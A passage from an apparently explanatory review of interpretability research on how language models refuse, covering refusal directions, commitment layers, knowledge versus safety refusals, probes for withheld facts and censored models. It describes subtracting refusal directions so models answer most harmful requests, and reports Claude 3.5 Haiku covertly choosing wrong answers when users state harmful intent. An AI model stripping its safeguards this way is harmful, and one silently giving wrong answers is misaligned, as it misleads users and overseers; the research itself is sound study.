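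Behavioural tests also suggest that Llama's refusal direction contains information needed for moral judgment. Removing that direction reduced Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. The equivalent change did not reduce OLMo's accuracy.

The contrast between the models depends partly on the chosen layer. At layer 12, OLMo's refusal transfer is 0.43, well above the 0.24 in the main experiment, and the gap between refusal and judgment is only 0.10. Layer 12 was also chosen freely from the range where Llama responded consistently to patches. Qwen2.5-7B falls between the two models, with a refusal transfer of 0.54 compared with 0.38 for harm alone. However, its 19 pairs are too few to show whether refusal depends on moral content as broadly as judgment does.

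### When a refusal becomes hard to undo

A model may use evidence of harm in its lower layers and then stop responding to changes in that evidence. The layer where it stops is its commitment layer. To find it, Reblitz-Richardson replaced activations from a harmful request with those from its harmless counterpart at different layers. The replacement should have lowered the refusal signal if the model had not yet committed to refusal.

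| Llama layer | Relative depth | Change after removing harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | −0.12 |
| 12 | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| 14 | 0.44 | −0.20 |
| 16 | 0.50 | −0.014 |

In Llama, the confidence intervals for the patch's effect exclude zero at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16 the interval runs from −0.084 to 0.052, so the patch had no consistent effect there. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal becomes fixed in Llama around layer 15. OLMo's signal still fell by 0.62 at layer 16, which suggests that refusal becomes fixed in OLMo at that layer or later. The effect sizes are not very stable, since a fuller version of the layer 12 test on Llama gave −0.57. The loss of a consistent effect is therefore more informative than the exact numbers.

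By layer 16, Llama had stopped responding to the removal of harmful content, but adding it still raised the refusal signal by 0.142 (interval 0.086 to 0.212). The 36 pairs in this test were close to the border between answering and refusing, so a lack of room to move probably doesn't explain the difference. The evidence of harm may instead have already reached components the patch didn't change. The refusal would then be hard to undo at that location but not completely fixed.

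Clear results from three models suggest that models using broader moral content also commit earlier. But the three models with clear results also differ in training, size and family, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the link as a hypothesis.

These experiments vary the moral content of a request but don't measure whether the model has retrieved the requested information. The recall experiments on 32-layer Llama models allow only a rough comparison. Names needed no further processing after about layer 5 on average, which leaves time for the model to recall that something is dangerous before layer 15, close to where Llama appears to commit to refusing. Answers also became readable at the final position around layer 15, but they didn't control the output until around layer 20. But those questions asked for harmless facts, so the timing could differ for harmful requests.

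## Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

A model may open its reply with the same "I'm sorry" whether it recalls too little to answer or detects a danger. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two kinds of refusal also share an internal mechanism in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They concluded that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in its last layers. If they are right, a model could commit to refusing a factual question before it determines whether the reason is missing knowledge or safety.

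### Four matched requests

Standard test prompts for the two kinds of refusal differ in subject and wording, which makes the models' activations hard to compare. Son and colleagues therefore built 213 sets of four prompts, where the prompts in each set share a topic and a template. In one set, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number and differ only in whose number it is.

| | Prompt the model should decline | Matched control it should answer |
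|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A resident of the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

Son and colleagues kept a set only if six models declined both prompts in the first column and answered both in the second. Three were the ordinary chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The other three were copies that the team had trained further, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals, so that all three families learned to refuse in the same way.

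For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference between the final-position vectors of the declined prompt and its control. With $K$ for knowledge and $S$ for safety, the two refusal shifts at layer $\ell$ are

$$d^K_\ell = \mathbb{E}_i\left[h_\ell(x_i^{K,\text{declined}}) - h_\ell(x_i^{K,\text{control}})\right],\qquad d^S_\ell = \mathbb{E}_i\left[h_\ell(x_i^{S,\text{declined}}) - h_\ell(x_i^{S,\text{control}})\right]$$

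and their alignment is the cosine

$$\cos(d^K_\ell, d^S_\ell) = \frac{d^K_\ell \cdot d^S_\ell}{\lVert d^K_\ell\rVert\,\lVert d^S_\ell\rVert}$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### How far the two shifts overlap

The alignment rose through the lower layers, peaked at a relative depth between 0.25 and 0.50, and stayed high after that. The table gives the peak and the accuracy, at that layer, of probes trained on one kind of refusal and tested on the other.

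| Model | Peak cosine | Trained on safety, tested on knowledge | Trained on knowledge, tested on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Llama, further trained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, further trained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gemma | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, further trained | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Son and colleagues also report that each shift, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the direction midway between the two. This adds no evidence, because the component always equals $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two shifts. Even perpendicular shifts would each have a component of 0.71.

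In two newer models, the cosine peaked at 0.72 and 0.78, so the result is stable for prompts built this way. With other prompts, the overlap is smaller. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built the knowledge direction in Qwen3-4B from trivia questions about invented entities and the safety direction from harmful instructions. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.19. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines from 0.25 to 0.68 in three models.

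Part of the high alignment may therefore come from how Son and colleagues matched the prompts. They drew both kinds from the same 20 categories, including surveillance, malware and weapons, and their filter accepted refusals regardless of the reason the model gave. A model might decline to look up Zane Carter's phone number partly out of concern for privacy. In the set containing that prompt, both declined prompts concern an individual and both controls concern an institution, so the shifts would also include this difference.

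### Why safety probes transfer better

Probes trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while probes trained on knowledge refusals scored only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component and that knowledge refusals also depend on something else.

The knowledge probes may have used an easier cue. They scored 95 to 96% on their own kind of refusal, compared with 82 to 86% for the safety probes. Invented names are less familiar than famous ones, but familiarity is a poor guide to whether a request is unsafe. Accuracy also depends on where a probe places its boundary, so a probe with a useful direction can still score poorly on new prompts. The asymmetry is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal have different cues, but it doesn't establish which part forms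 first.

The training runs provide some behavioural evidence of overlap. Safety training alone raised the share of trivia questions declined from 17% to 32% for Llama and from 12% to 42% for Gemma. Both models also answered fewer questions correctly, so the training did not just replace wrong answers with refusals. Knowledge training alone raised refusals on a set of harmful requests by 10 to 13 percentage points in all three families. The starting rates on that set are puzzling, though, because Llama declined only 21% of the requests, whereas the closely related model that Lim and colleagues tested declined nearly all of a sample from the same benchmark.

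### Testing "commit, then specify"

To find where the grounds for refusal appear, Son and colleagues took the part of the final-layer knowledge shift that the safety shift doesn't share. With $\hat d$ for a shift scaled to length 1 and $L$ for the final layer, this works out as the direction from the safety shift to the knowledge shift:

$$\hat d_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\hat d^K_L - \hat d^S_L}{\lVert \hat d^K_L - \hat d^S_L\rVert}, \qquad p^r_\ell = d^r_\ell \cdot \hat d_{\text{ref}}, \quad r\in\{K,S\}$$

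Both projections $p^K_\ell$ and $p^S_\ell$ stayed near zero through most of the network and separated sharply in the final layers. In the further-trained Llama, the logit lens suggests that the shared final-layer direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". The difference between the shifts has "Based" and "presently" at one end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other.

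The separation at the last layer is guaranteed because the axis runs from one shift to the other, so the informative result is the lack of separation in the lower layers. Son and colleagues repeated the analysis with axes from other layers and again found most of the separation in the upper layers. However, they didn't scale the shifts to the same length before projecting them, and residual stream vectors tend to grow with depth, which would enlarge any difference in the later layers.

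More importantly, the grounds for refusal could be present earlier in a form that this axis misses. A probe trained to tell knowledge refusals from safety refusals beat its chance level at every layer, though only by about 0.11 in AUROC. Son and colleagues also added the part of each shift specific to its refusal type at the layer of peak alignment, well before the final layers. In their example, the knowledge part made the model cite missing information, and the safety part made it cite safety concerns. Later layers can therefore turn a difference at that layer into different stated reasons.

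The model also has to recognize, at least partly, why it should refuse before it decides to. For example, Claude's refusal to advertise a dangerous mixture of cleaning products depended on recalling the danger. The model therefore more plausibly uses a late "specify" stage to put its reason into words than to work the reason out.

The evidence for an early commitment is also indirect. Peak alignment marks the depth where two averages are closest in direction, but the outcome might still change after that point. Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiments tested this more directly for safety refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content stopped having a consistent effect around layer 15 of 32, near the top of the range where Son and colleagues found peak alignment.

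A similar experiment could test the whole account by replacing the neighbour's activations with Zane Carter's at successively higher layers. If the model commits to refusing before the reason is fixed, at some layer the replacement should change the stated reason but not the refusal. At that layer, activations from the management-office prompt should no longer produce an answer.

If models commit to refusing before they settle on a reason, the reason in a reply is weak evidence of what caused the refusal. The model could also decline before it has the requested fact at the final position. Rana found that answers become readable there at 47 to 71% of the depth, mostly above the range of peak alignment. The fact could be available at the name by then, since names need little processing, but the model might decline without using it.

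### Steering one kind of refusal changes the other

If both kinds of refusal share a commitment to refuse, changing one should also affect the other. Son and colleagues added each shift to prompts that the models normally answer. Refusals rose strongly in the further-trained Llama, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. The shifts can therefore cause refusals, but these tests don't show that ordinary refusals depend on them.

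Lim and colleagues combined directions from three kinds of harmless but unanswerable question: those whose answer is missing from a supplied text, mathematical problems without a solution, and questions with a false premise. They tested both adding and subtracting the combined direction. Adding it made models decline 88 to 93% of trivia questions they had previously answered.

The stated reason for refusing depended on which direction was added. With the knowledge direction added, Llama answered a question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony by saying there was no record of such a person. This claim was false, and the steering had caused it. With the safety direction added, Llama said it couldn't provide information on that. Overall, 87 to 96% of valid responses under the knowledge direction cited missing information or a faulty question, while 96 to 100% under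 the safety direction cited safety.

Subtracting the knowledge direction raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from almost none to between 72 and 100% on a set of 100, while subtracting a random direction of the same strength changed little. When Lim and colleagues removed the part of the knowledge direction that overlaps with the safety direction, the effect weakened substantially in Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama the share answered fell only from 88 to 87%. In Llama, at least, the geometric overlap doesn't explain why subtracting the knowledge direction reduces safety refusals.

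The safety direction also affects how a model responds when it lacks knowledge. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film. The model first noted that it didn't recall her. When they subtracted the safety direction, it described her as one of the main characters and invented an actress for the part.

These effects are consistent with a shared component, but they don't show that it acts before the grounds for refusing are available. Lim and colleagues' knowledge direction also made models hold back on open-ended conversational prompts, so it may represent a general tendency to withhold an answer. There is also evidence for separate components. Lim and colleagues report that Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* found that the two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B don't depend on the same dominant direction. Joad and colleagues found that many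 non-safety refusals persisted when they removed the safety direction.

### Opening words and self-knowledge in small models

A signal that looks like a commitment to refuse could be little more than a choice of opening words. Kazei trained a probe on the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B to distinguish upcoming refusals from wrong answers. The ten tokens that the probe's direction promoted most were all forms of "as", the word that usually opens this model's refusals.

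Kazei then added this direction at the final prompt position for questions the model had answered wrongly. At one strength, 97% of the replies opened like a refusal, but only 30% were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its vectors, produced about the same share of refusals. Subtracting the direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left at least 93% of correct answers correct, so the direction had little effect on whether the model could produce the fact.

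Kazei intervened after the last layer, where a change can affect the rest of the reply only through the first token. The match with forced opening words therefore follows from the model's architecture and is weaker evidence against an earlier commitment than it appears. In Gemma 2 2B, where he intervened at layer 19 of 26, moderate pushes turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for pushes in random directions.

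Llama 3.2 3B also carries information about whether its answer will be right. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Kazei found that a probe predicted correctness better than the best of several classifiers that used only features of the question, by a margin of 24.9 percentage points. Llama declined 63% of those questions, so the probe might have been detecting upcoming refusals. But when Kazei excluded the refusals, 20.8 points of the margin remained, or about 83%. The same fraction remained on a second set of questions. The margins with and without refusals come from different grading methods. Qwen's PopQA margin was only 4.4 points, and a check with other labels still supported this contrast between the models.

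Before Llama writes its first word, the final position already holds information about whether an attempted answer would be correct, and most of this information is separate from the refusal signal. It is relevant to a knowledge refusal, but Kazei didn't test whether the refusal uses it, or whether the knowledge-refusal direction matches the one for safety.

### Do refusals track missing knowledge?

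A model that becomes more willing to refuse may decline more questions without getting better at choosing which ones. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, separate these two abilities with a measure they call the Refusal Index. If $r_i$ is the probability that a model declines question $i$ and $w_i$ the probability that it would get the answer wrong, the index is

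$$\rho_S = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\mathrm{rank}(r_i),\ \mathrm{rank}(w_i)\right)$$

The measure equals 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two likelihoods are unrelated.

One run through a set of questions doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues use two. In the first, the model may decline. In the second, they instruct it to answer the questions it declined. This sorts every question by whether the model declined it and whether its answer was wrong. They then estimate the correlation $\rho$ between two underlying normally distributed variables that best explains the four counts, and convert it with

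$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

Across 16 models, the index agreed well with a more compute-intensive method that samples 100 answers to each question. Pan and colleagues also gave five models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. On average, the refusal rate varied by 39% of its mean across these prompts, while the index varied by 9% of its mean. Telling a model to be cautious therefore mostly changes how often it refuses and barely improves its choice of which questions to refuse.

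On questions drawn from Wikipedia, five models averaged 0.48 on the index, well short of perfect. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences between models' index scores on another question set, and model family predicted the scores better than size did. Claude models scored highest. Pan and colleagues suggest that a developer's training data and methods matter more for the ability the index measures than a model's size or general accuracy.

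## Whether a model retrieves the facts it declines to state

When a model declines to state a fact, the fact may stay unused in the model's weights, reach the vector at the subject's name through subject enrichment, or get as far as the final prompt position. Evidence that the fact is at one stage doesn't show that it reached the next.

### Reading declined values from a neutral sentence

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) searched models' representations of each entity's name for information the models declined to give. They asked the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi-6B for numerical attributes of 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 fictional people. Some questions asked for ordinary statistics, such as population, while others were ill-defined or invited prejudice, such as the average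 IQ of an occupation. On average the models declined 63% of the time, but the rate varied greatly by model and attribute.

| Attribute | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of a country | 0% | 83% | 1% |
| Average IQ in a country | 79% | 96% | 58% |
| Average IQ in an occupation | 80% | 84% | 22% |
| Share of women in an occupation | 10% | 100% | 7% |
| Share of an occupation with a criminal record | 100% | 100% | 17% |

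The researchers elicited a reference value from the model for each entity and attribute. In a separate run, they gave the model only the sentence "This document describes [entity]" and recorded the vector at its last token. They then trained a probe to predict the reference values from these vectors. If each row of $A$ is the vector for one entity and $y$ lists the values, ridge regression gives the weights

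$$\hat w = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top y$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a probe could fit 222 countries perfectly by chance, because each vector has thousands of components.

On held-out entities, the correlation between predicted and elicited values for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, most correlations in Gemma 2 9B were around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the values. The two smaller models did worse on occupations, though many of their correlations were still around 0.6. Probes for political leaders and fictional people were much less successful. All these figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the layer that gave the best result.

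The neutral sentence doesn't mention IQ or any other attribute, so whatever the probe reads must become available whenever the model processes the name. This fits the broad loading of facts that Geva and colleagues described. The result doesn't show that the model brings the value to the final position while refusing, because the neutral run contains no question to refuse. In a real question, words before the name could also change what the model loads at the name.

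Part of the value may form only in response to the question. When Shrivastava and Holtzman took the vectors from the prompts that had produced the reference values, correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case for one set of values but changed erratically for another. They acknowledge that the model may make up some values when asked.

### Facts, estimates and word associations

The probe's targets are the model's own estimates, many of which can't be checked against a true value. A high correlation therefore shows that the model's answers can be predicted from its vectors, but doesn't show that those vectors contain accurate information about the entity.

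Even when a probe can predict an estimate, the model may not store it as a value. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated several well-known probing experiments with static word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that record which words tend to occur together. No language model processed the text. The embeddings accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places and 42 to 57% of the variation in historical figures' years of death. Probes on Llama 2 did considerably better, but static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries matched Llama 2 7B on year of death.

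These static-vector results correspond to correlations of about 0.65 to 0.77, similar to many of the occupation results. The tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But a probe could plausibly predict an elicited IQ for "surgeon" from words that often appear near it, such as "university" and "hospital", even if the model had never formed an estimate before being asked. Running the same static vectors on the occupations would show how much of the correlation requires a language model.

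A probe for one attribute may also detect another. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that area, population and latitude were more closely linked in models' vectors than in reality. A probe trained on countries' elicited IQ values might therefore pick up wealth or latitude.

The evidence for stored information is better when true values exist. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) compared language models' written estimates of economic statistics with those of a linear model trained on the language models' vectors and a few dozen known values. Across language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the linear model was often more accurate, especially for less common statistics. A language model can therefore hold useful numerical information that doesn't reach its reply, although the models in this study were answering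 inaccurately rather than refusing.

### What survives chat training

Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models' vectors and answers, then applied them unchanged to the chat models. For many attributes, these probes predicted the chat models' values about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. The probes transferred best for countries and often poorly for political leaders and fictional people. Chat training therefore seems to leave much of the information at the name in the same form, while teaching the model to decline questions about it.

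To test whether the models use this information, the researchers elicited judgments on 15,000 random pairs of entities for each attribute, such as which of two countries has higher income inequality. They converted the judgments into one score $s_i$ per entity with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes

$$P(i \text{ ranks above } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for both an occupation's average IQ and its share of women. The model had declined only 10% of the direct questions about the share of women, so that correlation is weak evidence about refused information.

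Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models use what the probes decode. The correlation supports only the weaker claim that a model's numbers and comparisons are consistent with each other. Both could come from the same associations with the entity's name, without involving the probe's direction. A causal test would change the vector along that direction and check whether the comparisons change. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) made such changes for ordinary numerical properties and found single directions that shifted the value a model stated, but it didn't cover answers that a model declines to give.

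### Do models know more than they output?

The wider dispute over hidden knowledge mostly concerns wrong answers, but it bears on refusals too. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of answer pairs in which a scoring method $S$ ranks the correct answer $a$ above the wrong answer $\tilde a$:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

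where $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal vectors gives a clearly higher $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities.

The researchers tested three chat models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or married a given person, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. A probe on the vectors beat every output score, by an average of 40% in relative terms (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer first although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, while the output scores had no training.

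Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge of this kind is already in the output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, while the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.887 without any training. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, although "YES" always scored higher than "NO". Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%.

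Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for an uninformative answer:

| Explanation | Probe on the vectors | Difference in output scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Informative | Informative, but always on one side of the threshold |
| Concealed | Informative | Uninformative |
| Undetected | Uninformative | Uninformative |

Under this scheme, the small model was mainly miscalibrated. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. These were logic problems, so the result may not carry over to recalled facts. But it raises the possibility that a declined fact has a high output score and ranks below the opening of the refusal.

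How much a probe adds depends heavily on the baseline. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026, *Correctness Is a Direction*) used a direction fitted to 50 examples to raise Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 44% to 67%. The 44% baseline scored each answer by the probability of its exact wording, which penalises correct answers that the model would phrase differently. Gains were smaller in other comparisons. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several output signals and found that adding internal vectors improved the AUROC for detecting errors by only 0.002 to 0.06. Kazei found that internal vectors from Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 percentage points over features of the question, which was within the noise.

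According to Kazei, signals for refusal should be clearer than signals for correctness because the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its vectors must encode this. Correctness depends on the outside world, and the model needn't represent it. Still, some information about correctness seems specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own vectors with probes on another model's vectors, using questions where the two models disagreed. The model's own vectors predicted its correctness better in all nine factual tests, but not in mathematics.

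### Political facts that models withhold

Some models from Chinese developers refuse questions about sensitive political events or answer them falsely. These questions often have checkable answers, unlike questions about an occupation's average IQ, so researchers can test whether the facts are still stored in the model.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, compared two censored Qwen3 models' answers to 90 questions with more than 1,500 established facts. The models often gave false answers but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. When asked to judge their own answers, they identified the false ones almost as well as a model without this censorship. The correct answers are strong evidence that the facts remain in the weights, but they don't show that the models retrieve those facts in the runs where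 they withhold them.

A change of language can have the same effect. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that GLM-Z1, a 9-billion-parameter model, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused some questions on the same topics in Chinese. The model must store the relevant facts, though it might retrieve them less well from a Chinese prompt.

Knowledge and censorship aren't always separable inside the model. Frank computed a direction that distinguishes politically sensitive prompts from matched controls, then removed it to test its causal effect. This eliminated refusals in Qwen3-8B, but 39% of the replies described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and another 20% gave a wrong date. Removing a safety-refusal direction led to no wrong events, and 6% of replies gave a wrong date. The political direction therefore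 seems to carry information about the subject as well as the tendency to refuse. Some of the removals were strong enough to damage the text in general, which may explain part of the effect.

Three other models named no wrong events after the same kind of removal. Frank takes this as a sign that facts and censorship are separate in these models. However, the number of accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 of 32, so the test doesn't show that the removal made many withheld facts available.

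Withholding can also show up as a low probability for the true statement. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, scored 31 political facts in Qwen3-8B-Base against false alternatives:

$$\text{margin} = \log P(\text{true statement}) - \max_i \log P(\text{false statement}_i)$$

A positive margin means the model scores the true answer above the alternative. The margin was positive for 8 of 9 neutral facts, 2 of 9 pointed ones, 3 of 8 accusatory ones and 1 of 5 provocative ones. Sanchez concludes that the model stores the facts but suppresses them as the framing becomes more hostile.

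The facts also differ between the levels, which weakens that conclusion. The neutral fact about Tiananmen is that the government deployed the military against protesters in 1989, and the provocative one is that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre. A model could have learned the first but not the second. This is also a base model, so its preferences probably reflect its pretraining text rather than refusals learned in chat training.

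### A readable answer and a decision

Finding the answer at the position where the model is about to write would be better evidence of retrieval, but a probe there may only be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the answer from the next word as models wrote out their reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers. They took vectors from the token just before the text first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these vectors to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

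| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probe could barely detect the final answer, even though all of these runs ended correctly. When Han and colleagues added an artificial final-answer signal to Qwen's vectors at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%, so the probe was not simply too weak. It could still have missed a real signal in a different form.

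The pattern reversed in Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with four options. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next option mentioned. The model, task, probe and positions all differed from the first experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. A causal test also didn't establish when the model selects its answer, because the intervention failed its check. Steering towards another candidate at the point of answering changed none of 400 answers.

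This confusion can't explain the results from the neutral sentence, because the model isn't about to write an IQ value there. The confusion matters more for evidence from the final prompt position, where the next word is usually the answer.

### An answer present during a refusal

When a model refuses, the next word it produces is part of the refusal, not the answer. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether the withheld answer is present in the model at that moment. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options, A and B, in two versions. One version asked for the letter, and the other instructed the model to withhold it for safety reasons and refuse.

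In the refusing version, the model never gave the answer, but a linear probe at the token where it began its refusal recovered the correct letter without error on held-out data. The model had therefore identified the correct option and carried that information to the final position, although its reply didn't need it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing attribute extraction during a refusal.

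When the model refused, its output scores favoured the correct letter over the wrong one in half of the cases, as they would if it were guessing. But a constant preference for one letter could produce the same result even if the scores otherwise tracked the correct answer. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the answer was missing from the output scores. The answer may have been concealed in Villuri and colleagues' sense or only miscalibrated.

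Liu and colleagues also copied vectors between the two versions. Copying a vector from the answering run into the final position of the refusing run always restored the answer. This shows that later layers can still use an answer at that position. It doesn't show that the refusing run had retrieved the answer, because the copied vector supplied it. Copying from the refusing run into the answering run produced no explicit refusals when the researchers changed one position, but 84% when they changed three. Refusal therefore seems to use information from several positions near the end of the prompt.

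The model only had to choose between two printed options, which is easier than recalling a name or date. It was also refusing because it was instructed to, whereas a refusal learned in safety training might stop the answer from reaching the final position. Liu and colleagues also ran copying tests on harmful requests, but those requests have no fixed pair of options, so the tests measure whether the model answers or refuses, not whether a particular fact is present while it refuses.

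## When harmful intent makes Claude choose the wrong answer

A refusal learned in training can also interfere with an answer that the model has already recognised. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a set of 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm. The model answered all 129 correctly without the statement, but only 62 (48.1%) when the statement came first. In the other cases it picked the wrong letter, so the reply gave no sign that the model was withholding anything.

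Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, and a model that always chose the wrong option on purpose would score close to zero. The model could therefore have reached this accuracy by guessing on every question, or by reliably changing its answer on about half of them.

Goel and colleagues tested three explanations in turn. The harmful statement might change which option the model takes to be correct. The model might select the right option as usual and reverse its choice near the output. Or refusal features might stop it from selecting the right option at all.

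### The model still recognises the right option

To test the first explanation, Goel and colleagues used a "correct answer" feature, which is active on the tokens of an option the model treats as correct. They added up its activity over each option. The harmful statement lowered the right option's total, but that total still exceeded the wrong option's in about 93% of cases.

The remaining 7% is about nine questions. Even if the model got all nine wrong, the feature would still have favoured the right option in 58 of the 67 wrong answers. So a change in what the model represents as true can't explain most of the errors, although the lower totals suggest that the harmful statement weakens recognition somewhat.

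This reasoning depends on the feature meaning what its label suggests. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had studied the same kind of feature in this model by asking which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. The feature was active on "1945". When they weakened it there and strengthened it on another option, the model's answer shifted, so the feature influences the choice.

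A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that a correct-answer feature can't be the main way models answer multiple-choice questions in general. If the options come before the question, the model can't mark one as correct while reading it, because it hasn't seen the question yet. Yet three Llama 3 models, each tested on a different type of question, relied on nearly the same attention heads whether the options came before or after the question. The post's author acknowledges that two mechanisms could share those heads. The objection is also weaker for Claude, where Kamath and colleagues changed the feature directly, but it is a reason not to treat the feature as a complete record of what the model recognises.

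### How an attention head chooses between options

After the model marks an option as correct, answer-selection heads have to carry the chosen option's letter forward to the position where the model replies. How much a head takes from each earlier position depends on two kinds of vector, called queries and keys. The query comes from the position that is about to produce the answer and represents the kind of information needed there. Each position the head can read has a key, which represents the information available at that position. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and a higher score means more attention to that position.

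Kamath and colleagues showed how to split this score into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving out constant terms and whatever the feature dictionary fails to capture,

$$s = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,w_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on the query side, $b_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ on the key side, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength with which the head's weights connect them. If $w_{ij}$ is positive, the pair draws attention to that position, and if it is negative, the pair pushes attention away. Counting only the two options, the right one receives the share

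$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{e^{s_{\text{right}}}}{e^{s_{\text{right}}}+e^{s_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

In an invented example, a query feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed" has activity 1. The correct-answer feature has activity 2 on the right option and 0 on the wrong one, and the connection between the two features has strength 1. The attention scores are 2 and 0, so the right option gets 88% of the attention.

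Now suppose the user has announced a harmful purpose. A refusal feature with activity 1 joins the query side. A harm-detection feature has activity 3 on the right option, which would help the user more, and 0.5 on the wrong one. The connection between refusal and harm detection has strength −1. The scores become

$$s_{\text{right}} = 2 - 3 = -1, \qquad s_{\text{wrong}} = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5$$

and the right option's share drops to 38%. The correct-answer feature is exactly as active as before, but the head now takes more from the wrong option.

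This only works if the harm-detection feature is stronger on the right option. If its activity were 3 on both options, the scores would be −1 and −3. The difference would still be 2, so the probability of the right option would stay at 88%.

### Refusal disturbs the selection

The second explanation, a late reversal, predicts that the answer-selection heads still attend mostly to the right option and that a later component, such as the last MLP, flips the answer. Goel and colleagues found instead that the heads often attended to the wrong option and carried its letter forward, so the error starts no later than the attention step.

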